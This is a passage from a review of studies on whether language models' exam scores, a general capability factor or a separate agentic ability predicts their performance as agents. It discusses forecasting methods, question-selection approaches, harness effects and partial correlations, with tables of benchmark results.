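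By the fitted formula for AgentBench, a Llama 2 chat model would need roughly 120 times as much training compute as the largest one to match GPT-4's predicted score. The largest Llama 2 chat model has a predicted score of about 0.08, while GPT-4's exam scores give a prediction of about 0.38 (assuming 0.9 on GSM8K, which has little weight in this formula). Each tenfold increase in a Llama 2 chat model's training compute adds 1 to the quantity inside σ, enough to raise a predicted score from 0.08 to 0.18. Extrapolating that far and getting GPT-4 about right is impressive, although the models used for fitting also included some stronger than Llama 2, such as GPT-3.5.

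However, three predictions about two kinds of model are too few to show how large the error usually is, though they do show that exam scores can predict agentic scores. Ruan and colleagues also held out the strongest fifth of the models on AgentBench. Their formula followed the general trend but somewhat underestimated how well those models performed as agents. They later checked their published formulas on 20 newer models, but they report results only for single-response tasks.

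The predictions also used three components rather than the general one alone. When Ruan and colleagues varied the number, two or three components predicted agentic scores best. In the AgentBench formula, the third component's weight is larger in magnitude than the first's (−2.82 against 2.32), but models differ much less along the third component, so it affects predictions less than its weight suggests. The formulas also weight HumanEval heavily, and this is a main argument for the view that programming ability is the link. The study therefore supports the claim that exams predict agentic performance but does not show that one factor is enough.

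### Forecasts from release dates and ratings

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested how well such methods would have predicted the scores of models that did not yet exist. They compared six forecasting methods. Each starts from a model's training compute or release date, and either predicts the benchmark score directly or first predicts a general measure of capability and uses that to predict the score.

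The two general measures were the first principal component and the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. As in chess, a model gains more points for beating a stronger opponent.

They tested each route on 38 models by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) for models that were among the best of their time, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

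| General measure of capability | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method predicts the first component from release date and then the benchmark score from that component, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. In a separate test, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores from each model's actual value on the component instead of a forecast. They excluded the benchmark they were predicting when they built the component, which prevents the circularity that inflates many correlations with the general factor. The typical error was 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date. This is good evidence for a general factor, but all six benchmarks in these tests were non-agentic.

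For their agentic forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo instead of the first component, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating while many lack some of the benchmark scores. Elo and the first component are related but far from identical, with a linear fit between them explaining 74% of the variance. The forecasts therefore test whether a general rating of a chatbot's answers predicts its success as an agent, which is close to, but not the same as, the claim about the general factor.

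They made forecasts for three agentic benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (computer security challenges) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where a score of 1 matches human experts). For the first two, they made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best published harness.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple harness | Forecast for January 2026, best harness |
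|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified is the easiest of the three to check because developers report scores on that benchmark most widely. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for the best harness. That error is small compared with the progress Pimpale and colleagues had to predict. When they made the forecast, the best score in their own tests was 34%, and the best published score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62%. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for new models that reason at length before answering, but this forecast was slightly too high.

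But a good forecast of this kind is weak evidence that agentic success follows from general capability. Elo ratings and agentic scores both rose steadily, so extending both trends would give a reasonable forecast even if developers had improved agentic skills separately. A better test is to compare models available at about the same time and see whether those with higher Elo ratings are also better agents.

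The data that Pimpale and colleagues published allow a rough version of this test. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in the same simple harness, and 14 of those have Elo ratings. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.79, which is strong. Yet models with nearly the same rating could differ a lot:

| Model | Elo rating | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1285 | 20.6% | 12.5% |
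| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1284 | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1274 | 7.8% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1268 | 26.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1268 | 16.4% | 7.5% |

The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more than four times as many SWE-bench problems as GPT-4o mini, though its Elo rating was only ten points higher. Both models ran in the same harness, so the harness cannot explain the gap. People who compare chatbots may reward a pleasant style, which raises a model's rating without making it a better agent. In that case Elo is a poor measure of general capability, and a factor built from exams might do better. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may have been better agents than their general capability implied. These data cannot separate the two explanations.

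### Replacing an agentic benchmark with a hundred questions

The most direct recent test is *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026). Running an agentic benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model. As a cheap substitute, PACE selects 100 questions from existing non-agentic benchmarks and uses a model's answers to predict its agentic score.

The study used 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 44,238 candidate questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks. The targets were four agentic benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multimodal involve repairing software, and SWE-bench Multimodal includes screenshots and diagrams. SWT-bench involves writing tests that expose a bug, and GAIA consists of questions that need web browsing and other tools. Every model ran in the same harness, OpenHands, so differences between harnesses could not distort the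 comparison.

PACE works in four steps:

1. For each question, it computes the rank correlation between models' scores on the question and their scores on the agentic benchmark. It ignores the sign, so a question that better agents tend to get wrong can be as useful as one they tend to get right.
2. It also measures how much each question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of answers, whatever the agentic benchmark.
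3. It fills part of the set of 100 with the questions that have the highest correlations, and the rest with questions that do well on both measures.
4. It fits a formula that turns a model's answers to the 100 questions into a predicted agentic score.

To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the omitted model's score. They repeated this for all 14 models.

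| Agentic benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation, predicted and actual scores | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

An average error of 3.8 points is small for a method that costs less than 1% as much as running the agents. With only 25 questions, the average error was 4.0 points. If agentic success depended mainly on something that single-response questions cannot measure, these predictions should have failed.

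The small errors make the predictions seem more accurate than they are, though, because the models' scores are close together. On SWE-bench Verified, Song and colleagues also tried lasso regression, a standard method that selects questions and fits the formula in one step. Its predictions had an average error of only 2.8 points, but their rank correlation with the actual scores was 0.15, which made them almost useless for ranking the models. The correlations are therefore more informative than the errors. PACE's ordinary correlation with actual scores averaged 0.74 across the four benchmarks, which corresponds to a little over half of the variance.

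With 44,238 questions and only 13 models to learn from, some questions will match the agentic scores by chance. If every question were pure noise, we would still expect about 45 to correlate at 0.8 or more, in either direction, with any given set of agentic scores. This estimate assumes finely graded scores, and the number changes when questions are marked simply right or wrong, as many real ones are. Leaving out a model guards against chance matches because they don't help predict the fourteenth model's score.

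The test doesn't account for similarities between related models. The sample includes three Claude models and two each from the GPT, Gemini, Kimi and MiniMax series, so 11 of the 14 models had at least one close relative among those used for fitting. Predicting GPT-5.2 is easier when GPT-5.2 Codex is in the sample. A model from a new developer, or one with unusual training, would be a harder test, and Song and colleagues expect larger errors for such models.

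A more basic limit is that PACE selects questions because they predict a particular agentic benchmark, not because they measure general capability. Suppose agentic success depended half on general capability and half on some unrelated skill, such as keeping track of a long plan. Some of the 44,238 questions would probably draw on that skill too. PACE would select them along with questions that measure general capability, so its predictions could be very accurate even though the general factor explained only half of the variance.

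PACE's success is therefore evidence that non-agentic tests contain the information needed to predict agentic scores, but not that a single number can capture this information. PACE selected quite different mixes of questions for the four benchmarks, as one would expect if each needed its own mix of skills. But this could also happen under a single factor, because many questions would then be about equally good predictors and the choice among them would be random.

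One test would be to choose the questions without using any agentic scores, build a single general factor from them, and see how much worse the predictions became. If they were nearly as good, the general factor would account for most of PACE's predictive accuracy. Song and colleagues compared PACE with two other ways of selecting questions, but both also used the agentic scores.

### Models and harnesses

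Defenders of this view also have to account for the harness, the software around the model. If an agent's success depended mostly on the harness, even a perfect measure of the model's capability would predict little. The choice of harness can change scores a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness that Pimpale and colleagues built and 62% in the best published one.

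In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on a much larger scale, running eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran both in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model, and in its developer's own harness (Codex for GPT models, Claude Code for Claude models and Gemini CLI for Gemini models). Each of the 16 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times.

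Some benchmarks are much harder than others, and this accounted for about 75% of the variance in scores. Shi and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each benchmark its own baseline and estimates how much each language model and each harness raises or lowers scores. The best and worst language models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

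That ratio depends on which models and harnesses were compared. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses had been seriously developed. The ratio would have been much smaller if the comparison had used only the strongest models or included a badly designed harness.

The same paper also assembled a set of 82 especially hard tasks and tested nine models on it, eight of which were not in the main comparison. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks in Codex but only 19.5% in Terminus-2. That 8.5-point difference is larger than the 7.3-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 when each used its own developer's harness. Even so, the order of the models barely changed. The top five were the same in both harnesses, and the rank correlation across all nine was about 0.95. Changing the harness can therefore change a model's score a lot without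 making it much harder to predict which models will be better agents.

Shi and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the table of 16 combinations and 54 benchmarks. A single shared factor explained most of the variation, and the harnesses added one further direction. So when researchers look for a separate agentic ability in a table that mixes harnesses, some apparent differences between models' agentic skills may come from the software the models ran in.

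The benchmarks also overlapped heavily. Shi and colleagues picked 12 of them, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. The benchmarks whose results were hard to predict from the rest were specialised ones, such as one on financial analysis and one on reading figures from biology papers.

This supports the view less strongly than the range of benchmarks suggests. The 54 benchmarks include graduate-level science questions and multiple-choice exams as well as software repair, but every model took every benchmark as an agent. Even on exam questions, it worked in a harness with tools and wrote its answer to a file. The shared factor therefore shows that a model that is good at one kind of agentic work tends to be good at others. It doesn't show whether scores from exams taken without tools would have predicted the same ranking. The table also contains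 only eight distinct models, which limits how many separate abilities any analysis could find in it.

Agents also tend to fail in the ways this view predicts. Shi and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,028 failed attempts at hard tasks by three leading models. For all three models in both harnesses, the most common problems were wrong facts, errors in program logic and code changes that broke hidden tests. Such mistakes come largely from gaps in knowledge and reasoning, and exams can detect many of them. The exact proportions are uncertain because the classifier agreed only moderately with human labels.

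Running out of time is harder to explain by general capability. On the 82 hard tasks, agents ran out of time without giving an answer 453 times, compared with 361 near misses and 445 fundamentally wrong answers. The six weaker models ran out of time about twice as often as the three strongest (37% of attempts against 19%), so general capability probably helps. But the harness also made a large difference. On the same tasks, 42% of attempts ran out of time in Terminus-2, compared with 26% in the other harnesses. A single-response test gives little information about whether a model will finish a long task in time.

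## The view that agentic ability is partly a dimension of its own

Two models can do equally well on exams but differ in how well they work as agents. An agent has to gather information, notice when a step has failed and change its plan, often over dozens of turns, and exam questions rarely demand this. People who hold this view accept that general capability helps an agent, but they think another ability also helps and is much the same across different kinds of agentic work. If so, a model that repairs software better than its exam scores predict should also tend to be better than predicted at searching the web or operating a desktop computer.

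A model can be good at planning, writing code and checking the result and still combine these skills badly over a long task. This is an objection to Song and colleagues, who argue that SWE-bench calls for these three skills and that cheaper non-agentic benchmarks already measure them all. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, point out that an agent has to keep track of tool results and its own earlier decisions, whereas most tests of long-document reading supply a fixed text. Skill at one of these tasks may not carry over to the other.

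### A second dimension in benchmark scores

Epoch AI's component analysis, in which the general component explained about half the variance, also produced a second component. Its seven largest weights were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using ordinary computer programs | 0.35 |
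| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

The four positive weights all belong to agentic benchmarks, and they make up 54% of the component's total squared weight.

A high score on the second component means that a model does better at this agentic work than its results in mathematics and vision would suggest. The negative weights don't mean that agentic skill comes at the expense of mathematics. For any two components in PCA, the products of each benchmark's two weights must add up to zero. The weights on the first component are positive, so the second must include some negative ones.

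The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini both score low, so the component doesn't measure overall strength. Epoch AI thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and sees it as slight evidence that developers have to train different abilities separately.

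But SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, is missing from the table, so its weight on the second component must be between −0.26 and 0.26. Its weight on the first component is 0.23, higher than those of the four agentic benchmarks in the table, which are all 0.19 or less. The evidence for a separate dimension therefore comes mostly from computer use, office work and a game. Two of the three negative weights belong to visual tests, so the component might describe models with weak vision about as well as it describes good agents.

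There is also some doubt about whether the component is real, because it was only borderline significant in parallel analysis and many of the scores behind it were estimates. If only ten models had taken OSUniverse, for example, every other model's score would be a weighted average of five of those ten, and one unusual result could distort estimates throughout the column.

Mixing harnesses can also create a false dimension, but it probably doesn't explain all of this one. Shi and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for scientific agents in eight environments.

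A bigger problem is that another analysis grouped the benchmarks differently. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used, agentic web search was at the same end of the second dimension as competition mathematics, and coding was at the other end. If one agentic ability lay behind all agentic benchmarks, the two analyses should have grouped them similarly. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to changes in the AI systems that researchers evaluate. The benchmarks change as well. Epoch AI began tracking 22 more in June and early July 2026, some of them agentic (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A new analysis could strengthen the second component or break it up.

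### Four abilities instead of one

Better statistical evidence comes from an extension of the ECI, published in September 2026, that gives each model four abilities. It uses multidimensional item response theory, in which each benchmark draws on the abilities in different proportions:

expected score = g + (1 − g) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, and each loading a sets how much that ability counts on the benchmark. The loadings are not correlations, so they can exceed 1. d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the expected score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-option exam. Unlike Epoch AI's second component, an axis here can't represent being good at one thing and bad at another, because all the loadings are positive.

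For example, suppose one model has a scientific ability of 2 and an agentic ability of 0, and another has the reverse. A science test has a difficulty of 1 and loadings of 1.5 on scientific ability and 0.2 on agentic ability. Ignoring guessing, the first model should score 88% and the second 35%. On an agentic test with the two loadings swapped, the scores would swap too. A single-axis index cannot reproduce this, because it ranks the two models in the same order on every benchmark.

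The analysts who built the index named each axis after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. For the agentic axis, these are GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, which all give a model long tasks to work through. For a second axis they are abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, for a third they are science questions and research mathematics, and for a fourth they are older question-answering tests. As in Epoch AI's analysis, agentic work and hard mathematics are on different axes, but here software repair is on the same axis as the other agentic work.

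The analysts compared versions of the index by the probability each gave to scores left out of the fitting. They summed the logarithms of these probabilities, so a higher total means better prediction.

| Version | Shortfall from the final version |
|---|---|
| Four axes, both ordering assumptions (final) | 0 |
| Four axes, no ordering assumptions | 107 |
| Three axes, both ordering assumptions | 191 |
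| One axis | 1,000 |

The shortfall of the one-axis version is about 30 times its standard error. Four axes predict much better than one even without the ordering assumptions, so most of the improvement does not come from those assumptions.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the agentic axis. The table includes groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts, and a single axis fits them badly because people find ARC-AGI easy and specialist science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. The roughly 50 human scores are probably too few to explain the whole improvement. The table also lists the same model at different levels of reasoning effort as separate test-takers. When one version's score is missing, a near-copy's score may be present, and a more flexible index can make better use of it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged such variants for this reason.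 A better test would keep one version of each model, leave out the humans, and remove just the agentic axis.

The data are also sparse. Only 6% of the table is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the analysts made no assumptions about ordering, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The runs still differed after the analysts required experts to be at least as good as average people on every ability. They converged on one set only after the analysts added a weaker assumption, that each new release in a series of models tends to improve on the last.

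Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 small or older models differently from the other six. The models' positions differed only on the agentic axis. The human groups averaged 2.7 units lower on that axis in the four runs, but differed by only 0.04 on the science axis. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, and the best models' positions were unaffected. The index is therefore more informative about recent frontier models than about how they compare with humans or early models as agents.

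An axis can also reflect which tests were run on which models. The older question-answering tests that define the fourth axis were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and the analysts treat some of that axis's results as an artefact. Many agentic benchmarks, by contrast, have been run mainly on newer models, so part of the agentic axis could reflect a difference between generations of models.

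### How a general factor could sit above the axes

Four axes are compatible with a general factor if the axes correlate. They almost certainly do across models of different ages, because the best models have improved on both the agentic and puzzle axes. The assumption that new releases tend to improve also pushes the estimated abilities up together.

Kearns notes that factors also correlated in the earlier study by Burnell and colleagues, where comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. A general factor above all three could explain these correlations, and each of the three would still have some variance of its own.

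How much is left for a separate agentic dimension depends on the size of the correlation. Suppose an agentic benchmark correlates at 0.9 with agentic ability, so that this ability explains 81% of the variance in its scores. If agentic ability correlates with exam ability, a general factor can explain the overlap. Assuming that the factor is equally important to both abilities, the variance divides as follows:

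| Correlation between exam and agentic ability | Explained by the general factor | Explained by agentic ability alone | Specific to the benchmark or noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 8% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19% |

In the first two rows, someone who emphasises the general factor and someone who emphasises a separate dimension could both be right. A dimension that explains 16% of the variance is small compared with the general factor, but it could easily determine which of two similar models is the better agent.

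### Exam scores against agent scores

*APTBench* offers another test of the view by comparing the exam scores of base models with the agentic scores of their finished versions. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Most correlations between five general benchmarks and four agentic ones were negative.

These results are weaker evidence against a general factor than they appear. Most models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while their SWE-bench scores ranged from about 20 to over 60. If exam and agentic scores correlated at 0.8 across all models, the correlation would be only about 0.26 among models whose exam scores spread a fifth as widely. With at most a dozen models and some scores missing, the observed correlation could then easily be negative by chance. The models also went through a lot of training between the two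 measurements, and this training differs between developers. A base model's exam score could therefore be a poor predictor of the finished model's agentic performance even if the finished model's exam score were a good one.

The finding that some models did well on several agentic benchmarks is more relevant to whether agentic ability is a separate dimension. GLM-4.5 was near the top in software repair, command-line work and customer service, even though its base model scored below 80 on GSM8K. *APTBench* suggests that such models may have a broad agentic ability. The view predicts this pattern, but a model with high general capability would also do well on all three, and one low mathematics score doesn't rule out that GLM-4.5 is such a model.

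As an alternative to ordinary exams, *APTBench* turns successful agents' work into about 6,000 multiple-choice and text-completion questions, many with very long prompts. In one type, the model sees the first few steps of a task and chooses the best plan for the next step. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Single-response questions can apparently measure some of what makes a good agent if they are drawn from agents' work. However, the comparison with ordinary exams isn't quite fair, because it leaves out several models included in the earlier comparison.

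The training data may explain some of the differences. Qwen3-4B averaged 39% on the software questions, while the similarly sized SmolLM3-3B averaged 24%. *APTBench* attributes this gap mainly to training data suited to agents. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter model with agentic pre-training that comes close to Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark. But models of equal size can differ in general capability, so neither comparison shows that the training improved only agentic ability.

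Li and colleagues ran ten finished models on agentic tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and on three benchmarks of reading long texts. They report weak correlations between the agentic and long-text scores, especially for coding and tool use.

But they correlated the sizes of the gaps between models, not the scores themselves. For each pair of models, they measured the gap on a reading benchmark and the gap on an agentic one, ignoring which model was ahead. If one model leads another by 20 points at reading and trails it by 20 points as an agent, the two results count as agreeing. The method also makes real relationships look weaker. For normally distributed scores, an ordinary correlation of either 0.7 or −0.7 would come out at about 0.45.

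The ordinary correlation between reading ability and agentic performance, calculated from the average scores that Li and colleagues published, is 0.46 when agents have to choose from a large shared set of tools and 0.69 when each task comes with only its own tools. Without GPT-5, the correlations fall to 0.21 and 0.55. Reading ability therefore seems to predict agentic performance moderately well, but ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

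The same data allow a rough test of whether agentic benchmarks share something beyond reading ability. When models use the shared tools, their scores on SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, correlate at 0.78. If we subtract from each score what the model's average reading score predicts, the residuals still correlate at 0.76. This is good evidence that agentic ability is partly a dimension of its own, because repairing software and finding facts are different tasks. SWE-bench's residuals correlate less strongly, at 0.47, with those of τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents.

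The correlation between the residuals for SWE-bench and BrowseComp is much weaker, at 0.35, when each task comes with only its own tools. Much of what the two benchmarks share may therefore be the ability to cope with a large set of tools, many of them irrelevant. This is plausibly part of agentic ability, but benchmarks that supply only the necessary tools would rarely measure it. The sample is ten models, so even the correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value of about 0.2. Reading long texts is also only one part of general capability, so a factor built from many exams might explain more of the overlap.

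*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar separation within mathematics. It compared final-answer accuracy with three skills: planning (choosing the next step of a partly finished solution), feedback (finding and correcting mistakes in such a solution), and action (carrying out a single operation, such as a calculation).

| Model | AIME 2025 (competition problems) | Planning | Feedback | Action |
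|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 34.2 | 48.3 | 80.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.5 | 28.7 | 21.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 20.0 | 30.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 53.7 |

Across these seven models, AIME scores correlate at 0.73 with action, 0.06 with feedback and −0.22 with planning. Llama 4 Maverick solved only 16% of the AIME problems but had the highest planning score. Taken at face value, these correlations suggest that a model's ability to solve a problem barely predicts its ability to plan the next step of a solution or correct a mistake in one.

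Some of the detailed scores make this hard to believe. GLM-4.7 solved nearly all the competition problems but got only 43.5% of the separate calculation questions right, and 4.4% of its formal statements passed a computer check. It may have had trouble with the required answer formats. The planning scores depend on how closely the model's next step matches the one in a reference solution, so a model that chose a good but different step could lose points. The test also involves no tools, and the model answers one question at a time about solutions that someone else may have written. By the definition used here, the test is a non-agentic test of skills an agent might need.

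### Working style and success

If agentic ability is partly separate from general capability, it might depend on habits such as planning at each step or studying a result before acting on it. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* measures such habits in 27,803 agent runs by 80 models. After adjusting for differences between tasks and harnesses, it retains 79 features of the agents' actions and language that were stable within tasks, fairly consistent across tasks, and different between models. Two factors summarise the action features, and four summarise the language features.

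| Factor | What a high score means | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Often says what it will do next | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses results before acting | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Energetic | Describes its own checks enthusiastically | −0.20 | −0.53 |
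| Absolutist | Uses many words like "never" and "always" | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Only planfulness has a clear positive relation to success, and it accounts for about 14% of the variance. Deliberation has almost no relation to success, though one might expect it to help just as much.

Planfulness may not cause the success, though. Newer models are both more planful and more capable, and the analysis doesn't control for general capability. If success correlated at 0.5 with release date, the correlation between planfulness and success among models of the same age would be only about 0.22. But the study also balanced successful and failed runs where it could, which would make the models' success rates look more alike and could make the measured correlation weaker than the real one.

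Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 are among the models that plan the most, while almost every OpenAI model plans less than average. This resembles the split in Epoch AI's second component, although that analysis covered earlier models. Planning at each step could help make Claude models relatively good agents, or it could be a habit that Anthropic's training happens to produce alongside agentic skill. Changing how much a single model plans and measuring its success on the same tasks would help separate the two explanations.

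## The view that programming ability links general capability to agentic success

Some models are better agents than their exam scores suggest, possibly because of their planning habits or because they write better code. Software repair and command-line work make up a large part of agentic testing, so programming might be the skill that matters most. On this hypothesis, general capability improves agentic performance mainly by making a model better at programming, and has little direct effect. Among models that program equally well, those with higher exam scores should therefore be only slightly better agents.

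### Mediation and partial correlation

Statisticians would call programming a mediator if it carries the effect of general capability to agentic success, as job knowledge may carry the effect of intelligence to job performance in humans. The usual check is a partial correlation. The analyst takes two variables, subtracts from each whatever a straight-line prediction from a third accounts for, and correlates what remains. With G for general capability, C for coding and A for agentic success, the partial correlation of G and A with coding held constant is

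(r_GA − r_GC × r_CA) / √((1 − r_GC²)(1 − r_CA²)).

Suppose that general capability correlates at 0.8 with agentic success and at 0.85 with coding, and that coding correlates at 0.9 with agentic success. If coding were the only link, general capability and agentic success would correlate at 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.765. The actual correlation of 0.8 is barely higher, and the formula gives

(0.8 − 0.765) / √(0.2775 × 0.19) = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15.

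By itself, general capability accounts for 64% of the variance in agentic success. After controlling for coding ability, it accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variance. When we hold general capability constant instead, coding ability and agentic success still correlate at 0.70.

This kind of result depends on measuring programming ability accurately. Suppose the correlations above are the true ones, but noise makes up a fifth of the variance in the coding scores. The two correlations with coding then fall to 0.76 and 0.80, and the partial correlation rises to 0.49, so coding seems to explain much less of the link than it does. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 14 models, a partial correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.65.

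Even a precise partial correlation near zero wouldn't show that programming ability causes agentic success. The same correlations would appear if programming practice improved both exam scores and agentic performance, or if agentic training improved programming, which then raised exam scores. A coding test might also measure general capability better than the exams do. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to deliberately change one skill and measure which others change with it.

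A fair test of whether programming ability links general capability to agentic success needs to measure programming with single-response benchmarks, such as HumanEval or the larger and harder LiveCodeBench, both sets of short programming problems. SWE-bench Verified is itself an agentic benchmark, so using it to measure programming ability would make the explanation partly circular.

### Why coding might matter so much

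An agent can act only through the tools in its harness, and a command line is the most flexible of them. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an agent whose only tool was a command line. One of the benchmarks they used, Terminal-Bench 3, covers seven fields, including science, hardware and media. The agent does all the work by typing commands and writing scripts, so a model that understands the science but writes faulty scripts will fail.

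Code also helps with problems that aren't about programming. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that models which learned to run code while solving mathematics problems also used it effectively for other kinds of reasoning.

The main statistical evidence for the hypothesis comes from the formulas that Ruan and colleagues used to forecast GPT-4's agentic scores. They converted the weights on the three components into weights on the original seven exams. Programming (HumanEval) had a heavy weight for both agentic benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. General knowledge (MMLU) also mattered for AgentBench, and school mathematics (GSM8K) for AgentBoard. Models that were better at coding than at other subjects thus tended to be better agents than their overall level implied. If agentic success depended on general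 capability alone, the weights should have resembled those of the first component, which averages all the exams.

The components also support this view. Among base models, the third component mostly reflects programming. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in exam scores, so most models' coding scores are close to what their other scores would suggest, but the few exceptions are informative about agentic success.

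However, three fitted numbers determine all seven weights, so the formulas can't separate the importance of HumanEval from that of anything else that varies along the same components. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and many of them could not reliably write a short function.

### Few coding questions in PACE

PACE, which predicts agentic scores from 100 non-agentic questions, seems at first to contradict the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the questions test each skill. Some questions test more than one of these skills, and others test none.

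| Agentic benchmark | Coding | Planning | Understanding images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 3 | 39 | 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 11 | 65 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 22 | 27 | 25 |
| SWT-bench | 0 | 56 | 44 |

Judging by the sizes of the 19 source benchmarks, about 16% of their questions involve coding, so a randomly chosen set would contain about 16 coding questions. Only the set for SWE-bench Multimodal has more. It has 22, of which 20 come from RepoBench, which tests finding the relevant code in a repository. The set for SWT-bench has none, although that benchmark requires the agent to write software tests. None of the four sets includes a HumanEval question, but HumanEval has only 164 questions in the pool, so any of them was unlikely to be chosen.

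Song and colleagues think PACE chose few coding questions for SWE-bench Verified because most of the models in their sample can already answer them. A question that every model gets right can't help predict which model is the better agent. Coding could still be essential to the work. Good eyesight is essential for flying a plane, but it doesn't help much in predicting which airline pilot is best, because they all see well. When models differ little in coding skill, the correlation between coding skill and agentic success is weaker, even if better coding would help each model just as much.

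Failed attempts also suggest that basic coding skill is no longer the main obstacle for strong models. Mehta and colleagues studied Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE, where agents must add new features to real software. Its median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the attempts they read closely, the model typically dropped a requirement, tested too narrowly, broke something that used to work or relied on an unchecked assumption.

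The explanation that everyone can code is incomplete, though. LiveCodeBench was one of PACE's sources, and strong models still differed on it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the scores of six models:

| Model | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified | τ²-Bench | Tool-Decathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.0 | 77.2 | 84.7 | 38.6 |
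| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 | 76.2 | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.3 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 82.6 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 17.6 |
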